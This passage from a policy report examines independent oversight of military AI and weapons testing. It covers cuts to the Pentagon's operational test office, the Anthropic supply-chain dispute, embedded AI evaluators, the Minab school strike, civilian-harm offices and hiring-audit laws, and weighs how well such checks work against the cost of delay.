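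Former senior defence officials accepted that weapons might reach troops sooner but feared losing independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Hegseth's complaint has some merit, since a tester who repeats work that a service has done well adds little but delay. But according to the August letter, the Pentagon had still not given Congress any analysis justifying the cuts a year later.

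GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The August letter also cites GAO but gives a starting figure of 126, and it is unclear why the two differ. The list of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. Even with the shorter list, the office had nearly four programmes for each civilian post in January 2026, compared with about three before the cuts if it started with 89 posts.

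GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff lost access for about two months to test data that a contractor had managed. GAO warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The office had also lost its senior civilian deputies, whose rank had helped it deal with the services on more equal terms.

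DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, does not oversee every weapon. The Pentagon has a faster route for prototypes and weapons it can field within a few years, and in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route. GAO raised the possibility that the services were using the route to avoid operational tests. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, published by the government watchdog POGO, reports that the Army's new rifle was also removed from the oversight list.

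### The 2027 budget and the response in Congress

After the staff cuts, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) also sought to cut funding for operational test and evaluation. Its *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $348.7 million for fiscal 2025, $336.1 million for 2026 and a request for $112.4 million for 2027, a cut of two-thirds from 2026.

Over the same period, the department wanted its total research and testing budget to grow from $210 billion to $344 billion. The office's account would drop from about 0.16% of that budget to about 0.033%. The proposed cut would save about $224 million, less than the $300 million Hegseth had promised.

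*House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee asked Hegseth to explain the reorganisation, noting a growing need for independent tests. The spending agreement for fiscal 2026 then gave the test account about $18 million more than the White House had requested, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax. Negotiators also added a statement of concern that was not legally binding.

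The fiscal 2026 defence act went further by requiring the secretary, in section 904, to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. The department asked for the two-thirds cut about four months after the president signed that act. Congress can refuse the cut more easily than it can make a secretary fill posts or listen to the people in them.

By the end of July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, wrote to Hegseth asking why (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). They asked 26 questions and gave him two weeks to answer. The letter is partisan and calls the cuts a "purge", but its main figures come from GAO.

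Lawmakers have also tried to add a remedy to the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) had a section on the office's deputy directors when it left committee in June. In the merged text that the House released in December, the section's heading also mentions the availability of annual reports, which suggests that negotiators had noticed the reports were missing.

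Meanwhile, the Senate committee's June draft would have given the office the added duty of ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Kelly bill would also rely on the director's certification. Either duty would require machine learning specialists, who would be hard to hire on the requested budget.

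### Silence about senior reviews

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. After the department revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, its officials stopped answering questions about such reviews. In September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, a spokesperson said that the department could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system" and did not explain why. Another official said that reviews under the new version had begun but that the details were classified.

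The public therefore cannot tell whether the reviewing officials have ever refused to approve a weapon. Lawmakers have more information because they now receive annual reports and notices of waivers.

A military has good reason not to reveal that a particular drone is under review, because an enemy might learn that it exists and roughly when to expect it. A yearly count of weapons reviewed, approved, returned and refused would reveal much less. The 2019 answer of zero was in effect such a count.

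### Whether a supplier can act as a check

A company that makes AI for an armed force is outside the chain of command and can refuse to sell. Anthropic tested that power in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. It would supply its Claude models for most military work, but not for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose.

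Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though it accepted that such weapons might one day be needed for defence. It did not object to partly autonomous weapons. It also argued that AI could combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, and that existing law had not anticipated this.

TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding such matters for an elected government, and it worried that a supplier's restrictions might interfere with an operation.

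When the talks failed at the end of February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors not to do business with it. That label usually goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). American forces nevertheless used Claude in that year's campaign against Iran.

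Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two supply-chain laws, and challenges under one of them go directly to the appeals court in Washington. The company won the California case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the measures before her, which she called "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the government was punishing the company for criticising its position in public (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

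On 25 September the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative law blog, says the court's main point was that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) describes the result as a victory for Trump.

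Unless a later decision has changed this, in December 2026 the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from military contracts under one law, while Judge Lin's order still blocks the wider campaign against the company. A supplier can therefore refuse a use, and at least one court will protect its right to say so publicly. But it may lose the customer, which can turn to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February break with Anthropic.

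Suppliers are also poor judges of particular strikes. They may not learn how a force uses a model on a secret network, and they have little reason to disclose their own mistakes. In the water-truck case, the developer wrote the faulty update, so the driver could hardly rely on that company to object. A company can also change its limits on how its AI is used, as Google did in 2025.

The Pentagon's strongest point is that a company should not set the limits of war, and Anthropic's is that somebody needs to set them before the technology is in use. Congress could address both points by putting the limits into law. The Senate committee's June draft would have put some limits on weapons into law, but the Arms Control Association found it less specific on domestic surveillance than several rival bills.

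### The case against outside scrutiny

Secrecy is the most obvious objection to letting outsiders examine weapons. If a published report revealed that a munition ignores launchers carrying a water tank, the enemy could weld water tanks onto its launchers. Much of the evidence about a weapon therefore has to stay secret for a time, but people outside the force can still examine it. GAO's auditors hold security clearances, and DOT&E has for decades written public reports alongside classified ones.

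Publication can also wait until engineers have fixed a fault, as long as there is a deadline. Without one, a programme could avoid publishing by never fixing the fault. A government can also usually withdraw a security clearance it has granted, so an outsider who depends on one for a living is not much safer than an employee.

Closed hearings let lawmakers ask about secret weapons without informing an enemy, but they also limit what lawmakers can do with the answers. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that Americans would be alarmed to learn how their government interpreted a surveillance law, but secrecy rules prevented the senators from explaining why. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the mass collection of phone records. A closed hearing works best when the committee is willing to cut a programme's funding, which it can do without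 revealing why.

Expertise is a more serious difficulty. Caputo describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which governments need experts to manage complicated technology, but the experts' work becomes too complicated for outsiders to judge. Caputo's proposals are for civilian agencies, but two would also suit weapons. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests and versions, and a rule would specify which changes to a model require a new review. An outsider could then see from the dossier that a version of a munition's software had no test results, even without understanding neural networks.

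Insiders can lack expertise too. GAO found that job cuts had left Pentagon testers working on kinds of weapons they did not know well. An outside body with three good engineers might understand a recognition system better than an overloaded department office.

Supporters of faster fielding argue that troops die while reviewers deliberate. Hegseth wants a new command for autonomous warfare to begin operating by October 2027, and the two officials setting it up report directly to him (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The people who push for more autonomous weapons and the people who test those weapons will therefore have the same superior, and he has made clear that he prefers speed.

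Some of the delay comes from consulting testers too late. In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for most weapons spending largely did not involve testers early, when changes are cheap. By August 2026 the department had acted on none of the report's 13 recommendations, according to the lawmakers' letter.

Armies also value unity of command, in which each operation has one commander who answers for it. An outside committee that could cancel attacks would make it less clear who is responsible, and soldiers might die because of a decision by people outside the chain of command. This is a good argument against letting outsiders intervene during an operation, but a much weaker one against letting them test software beforehand or read the audit trail afterwards, because the commander still makes every decision during the operation.

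It also suggests that any outsider who does receive a veto should answer to a body such as a legislature, and not just to other testers. If an independent tester blocks an update that would have stopped an enemy attack, that body should be able to demand an explanation.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies began trying a different arrangement in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of the non-profit METR had access to the company much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

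OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms are better on publication than those of senior review, where the public learns nothing about individual weapons. They are weaker on appointment because a company picks its evaluators and could decline to renew an agreement. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for a regulator, and the bank cannot remove them.

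GAO has more control over its reports than either group of evaluators. It sent the Pentagon a draft of its report on DOT&E and included the department's technical comments "where appropriate", leaving its auditors in charge of the final text. The Pentagon still decides what is classified, so a military version of embedded evaluation would need someone else to settle disputes over redactions. The evaluators could send an unredacted copy to the defence committees, whose members could check whether the redactions protected sensitive details, such as a radio frequency, or hid an embarrassing test.

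The main attraction of embedding evaluators in a weapons programme is that they can raise questions quickly. GAO's audit of the testing office took from January to June 2026, which is quick for an audit but far too slow for reviewing a software update. An evaluator in the programme office could ask on the first day why the office had classed an update as minor.

### Who could have grounded the munition

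In the water-truck case, nobody outside the chain of command had the power to ground the munition during the twelve days after the update. DOT&E could have taken the matter to the secretary, but only if the munition was on its list and someone had told it about the new version. The inspector general and GAO would probably not have heard of the munition until after the driver died.

An inquiry by the inspector general or the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would be useful because either could start one without the commander's permission and compare what the programme office knew with what it told the commander. The secretary of defense could block the inspector general's inquiry on national security grounds, but would have to inform Congress. GAO might wait months for the records.

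The force would have needed a rule already in place to prevent the strike, because twelve days is too short to bring in outsiders and brief them. It could have set the control station to block the launch of any munition with new software until a tester from outside the programme entered a code. The programme office would then have needed the consent of someone it could not promote or dismiss.

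## Evidence that the mechanisms work

Locking munitions that had new software would have saved the truck driver only if a tester had then found the fault and someone with authority had kept the munition on the ground. Any check works this way. Someone finds a problem and reports it to a person with the power to act, and that person acts. The action then reduces harm or holds someone accountable for harm already done.

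If each of the first three links holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about half of all problems end in a fix (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). A ministry that counts reviews held or faults found by its red team therefore measures only the start of the chain. Most public evidence about military AI also concerns the start of the chain.

| Mechanism | Problem found | Reported to someone with authority | Acted on | Harm fell, or someone answered |
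|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and senior review | None public | Some reports to Congress, mostly closed | No known refusal of an autonomous weapon | None public |
| Ethics committees | Yes, mostly in policies | Yes | Sometimes, as when Axon kept face recognition off its body cameras | None public |
| Red teams | Yes, such as the 800 possible weaknesses in medical chatbots | Yes | Plans for fixes, but no published results | None public |
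| Operational testing | Yes, in many weapons | Yes | Yes, for older weapons | Likely, but not measured |
| Audit trails for AI weapons | None public | None public | None public | None public |
| Civilian-harm offices | Yes | Yes | Partly, until 2025 | None public |

The mechanisms may work even where there is no public evidence that they do. For example, a military lawyer may have talked an engineer out of a bad design without either of them telling anyone. But secrecy also means that outsiders can't rule out that a committee is mere ethics washing.

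The clearest case of testers stopping an American weapon is the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun whose computer picked out aircraft and ranked them as threats. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985 after it did badly in operational tests. The Army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it. The first three links all held, but nobody can say how many lives the decision saved, because the gun never went to war.

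### The American civilian-harm offices

On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US forces had followed a car for hours and suspected that men were loading containers of explosives into it. The *New York Times* found that the containers held water. The Air Force's inspector general attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias and recommended that strike teams include a red team to question their assumptions. The Pentagon did not discipline anyone for the strike.

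A year later the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. The department had set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, hired specialists and begun building a database of incidents. The Army had also revived its red-team school, partly to help staff avoid misidentifying targets.

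That month two senior officials proposed closing or shrinking the Center. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the programme had already stopped. The Army stopped funding the red-team instructors and the database, which was due to start operating in October 2025. The steering committee stopped meeting, and many of the specialists left or moved to other jobs.

Federal law still requires both the Center and a policy on civilian casualties. The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure compliance, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed one. The Joint Staff disputed several findings without supplying new evidence. In this case an independent body found and publicly reported a problem, but the people with authority declined to act.

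A letter from lawmakers, released by Representative Crow's office, cites press reports that the department has dismantled around 90 per cent of the programme. The Center's former chief of harm assessments called the inspector general's findings a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). An unreleased Pentagon report says the Center lost most of its staff and scrapped a records database while it developed an AI assistant to speed up its work, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

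There is no public evidence that the programme reduced civilian deaths, even in its best period. The inspector general checked whether the department had completed the 133 actions, not whether they had this effect. Staff at the combatant commands, who know the work well, warned that the cuts would increase civilian casualties and failed strikes, but this was a forecast.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) reports at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children. Other counts range from 156 to about 175.

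The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base that US forces were attacking that day, and its building had once been part of the base. In March, Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation. An unnamed official told them that a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault. By June the US had acknowledged that the attack on the school "correlated" with its strikes on the base, but it had not officially admitted harming civilians.

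*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces choose both targets and weapons for the campaign. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, so this rate does not show how long they had to check each target. Amnesty International USA has criticised the Pentagon for not publishing what Maven contributed to the choice of the school.

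Most accounts of how the mistake happened come from unnamed officials, often at second hand, and they conflict.

- An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because two computer systems were not connected. The Decoder takes this from the *Los Angeles Times*. A letter released by Senator Kaine's office adds that the department kept revalidating the school as a military target.
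- The targeting software displayed alerts to recheck old intelligence, and senior officers bypassed them for "expediency". Three sources told CNN this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- The Pentagon's unreleased report blames flawed intelligence, old images and overreliance on AI. This comes from Bloomberg by way of Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).
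- People, not AI, were to blame, because they worked from stale data. That is what sources told Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

These accounts differ on which link in the chain failed and who should answer for it. If the analyst's note sat in an unconnected system, the second link failed, and whoever was responsible for connecting the two systems has the most to explain. If officers dismissed alerts on their screens, the third link failed, and an inquiry should start with whoever authorised the shortcut. Both links may have failed. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, quoted by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, argues that some people failed to update a database and others built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal.

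The public does not know what staff expected Maven to do, which makes the charge of overreliance on AI harder to assess. Some Central Command personnel reportedly thought it would flag stale intelligence. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data, but after the strike it added functions that re-examine a target's intelligence for inconsistencies. These details come from Bloomberg's investigation, as summarised by Erfan (2026) in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. If they are right, the strike that killed the children led to a redesign.

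According to the same summary, Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one before the war, and no harm specialist reviewed the site. The cuts may have mattered, but they cannot be the whole explanation. The school had been separate from the base for about a decade, so the entry was already wrong throughout the years the Pentagon was building up its civilian-harm programme.

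### What has happened to the inquiry

The military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school's site, an official told the Associated Press (2026). A general from outside Central Command reviewed the strike and submitted a first version of the findings in April, according to lawmakers cited in a CNN story carried by KEYT. Central Command then held on to them. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not released anything by 26 November.

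In October 2015, a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military published its investigation within seven months and disciplined 16 people, but charged none of them with a crime. The Minab inquiry has taken longer, and no public record shows that anyone has faced consequences.

The CNN story also describes a possible reason for caution inside the government. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 2025 analysis of US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites undermined President Trump's account of their success, and the agency's director later lost his job. According to Crust News, CNN also found that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review of the Minab strike. The two events may be unconnected, but an analyst could reasonably see a risk in volunteering to do such a review.

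Congress has used its powers unevenly. In June, senators threatened in their draft of the defence bill to withhold three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget unless he handed over details of the strike (Bloomberg Government, *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike*, 2026). This is the kind of sanction Kun has in mind. But Mike Rogers, who chairs the House committee, said he did not know whether a person always approves strikes and was "not looking for detail like that" (NOTUS, *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*).

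In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, Crust News reports. A criminal court would require much stronger proof. The State Department rejected the mission's report as not credible.

### New York's hiring audits

Researchers have been able to study civilian audits much more closely. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, for example, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.67. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants that it uses the tool, but the law does not require it to act on a low ratio.

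Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

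In December 2025 New York State's comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The responsible department mainly waited for complaints and had received only two. It had looked at 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, staff misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

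Another study has a more encouraging result. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru published error rates for three companies' software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested new versions of the software on the same photographs. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent, Megvii's from 34.5 to 4.1 per cent, and IBM's from 34.7 to 17.0 per cent. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group.

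This is good evidence that naming companies can get faults fixed. It is weaker evidence that the audit caused the whole improvement, because the first audit did not test Amazon and Kairos, and the three named companies may have tuned their software to a known test. A lower error rate on photographs also does not show that fewer people were harmed.

### What carries over to armed forces

New York's experience suggests that a rule achieves little if the people it restrains decide whether it applies. Defence ministries give their staff similar choices. A programme office can call an update minor, and a manufacturer can describe a weapon as semi-autonomous to avoid senior review. A complaints system would fail for the same reason as New York's, because the truck driver's family would probably not know that software had chosen the target.

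Some of the obstacles are smaller in a military. New York City has to find out which of its thousands of employers use hiring software, whereas a ministry should have a list of its own weapons. The ministry can order every programme office to submit to a test and dismiss an official who refuses. Its investigators can also read internal logs that the students in New York never saw.

Publicity probably accounted for much of the effect in the face-analysis study, and it is harder to reproduce for military systems. A ministry could still run the same secret test on every supplier's software and show a legislative committee the scores and the companies' names. The larger difficulty is identifying errors. Buolamwini and Gebru could check results against labelled photographs, but after a strike the wreckage may lie in enemy territory, and nobody may ever establish what the target was.

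### The argument that checks cost too much

Hegseth made the bluntest official case against slow checks in his "speed wins" memorandum of 9 January 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote. He accepted "imperfect alignment", meaning that a system may not do quite what its users intend. He called for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

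The argument against long reviews is that a rival is adopting the same technology and will not wait for American reviewers. On this view, soldiers die during a year-long review for lack of a tool that mostly works, and the model is out of date when troops receive it. They may then find faults that no test range would have revealed.

The US military has tested equipment while rushing it into use before. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates rushed thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq because roadside bombs were killing soldiers in lighter ones, and he believed this saved many lives. Army testers in Maryland kept blowing up sample vehicles while the factories were building more.

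The strength of Hegseth's argument depends on how long the check takes. Suppose a new weapon would save four soldiers a month, and a review has a one-in-ten chance of catching a serious fault. The delay from a three-month review would lose 12 lives, so the review is worthwhile only if the fault would have killed more than 120 people. The delay from a one-day retest would lose about 0.13 lives, so the retest is worthwhile if the fault would have killed two. Hegseth's argument is a serious objection to a long review of an urgently needed weapon, but it has little force against the retest that might have saved the truck driver.

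The Iran war also raises doubts about the value of speed. American forces hit about 13,000 targets in a month with Maven's help, and by July Central Command's chief had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. Hegseth could fairly answer that speed might decide a war against a stronger enemy.

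### Weapons that endanger their own side

Supporters of testing reply that an unreliable weapon is a military problem even for a commander who cares little about foreign civilians. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three airmen. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their crews had been trained to trust the software.

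In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force reported that the Patriot's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had worked very poorly, and that many training exercises had already revealed the problem. The task force was puzzled that a thorough fix had never won enough support. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone.

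Trust in the Patriot also suffered. The day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot received a warning of a hostile radar and fired at a Patriot battery, damaging it. Commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018). A weapon on standby provides much less of an advantage, even if it was fielded early.

The Patriots stopped the nine missiles they engaged, so not deploying them until they were perfect might have led to more deaths than it prevented. A stronger criticism is that the Army already knew about the identification fault and could have fixed it without withdrawing the weapon. Officials interviewed by the DoD Office of Inspector General said that misidentifying targets in general wastes munitions and pulls staff away from their usual duties.

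### What a fair test would need

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, not that a machine rather than a human makes the decision. Without checks, he argued, a force cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. One terrible strike among 13,000 targets is not enough evidence to tell either.

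A yearly count of review outcomes would be a start, if it covered software updates and waivers as well as new weapons. A force should also record how long each review took and what troops did without in the meantime, because nobody can answer Hegseth's argument with numbers unless those records exist. A year with no refusals could mean that engineers fix faults before the review or that reviewers approve everything. To find out which, the force could secretly submit a file describing a system with a known fault and see whether the reviewers notice it.

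Red teams are usefully assessed by comparing the weaknesses they find with those that get fixed. Suppose a team reports 60 serious weaknesses in a year and programme managers mark 45 as fixed, a rate of 75 per cent. If only 30 of those fixes hold when the team repeats its attacks, the actual rate is 50 per cent.

Changes in incident rates are the hardest to detect because serious incidents are rare. If 4 in every 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target and a new check halved that rate, analysts would need about 12,000 strikes before the change and another 12,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. Each period would need nearly as many strikes as the first month of the Iran campaign. Near misses are more practical to measure. If they are ten times as common and the check also halves them, about 1,150 strikes in each period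 would be enough.

Comparing results before and after could still mislead, because a force that starts looking for mistakes will find more of them, and the fighting may move from the desert into cities during the comparison. Introducing the check in some units before others, in random order, would help separate its effect from changes in the war. Analysts from outside those units could examine a random sample of strikes without knowing which units were using the check. They would also need a common record of incidents, like the database the Army stopped funding.

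### How anyone would know that a check had saved the driver

Successful checks leave little evidence of the harm they prevented, so their funding is easy to cut. If a tester had blocked version 4.2 of the munition's software, for example, the truck driver would have finished his round without knowing he had been in danger.

Software offers an unusual way to see what a check prevented. For a month after blocking the update, the force could run the rejected version on images from real flights, with no weapon attached, and compare its labels with those of the version in use. Suppose version 4.2 would have marked 31 civilian vehicles as launchers and the older version marked 9. The tester would have spared operators 22 false alarms, at 15 seconds each. But if version 4.2 would also have found six real launchers that the older one missed, the commander could count those six against the delay.
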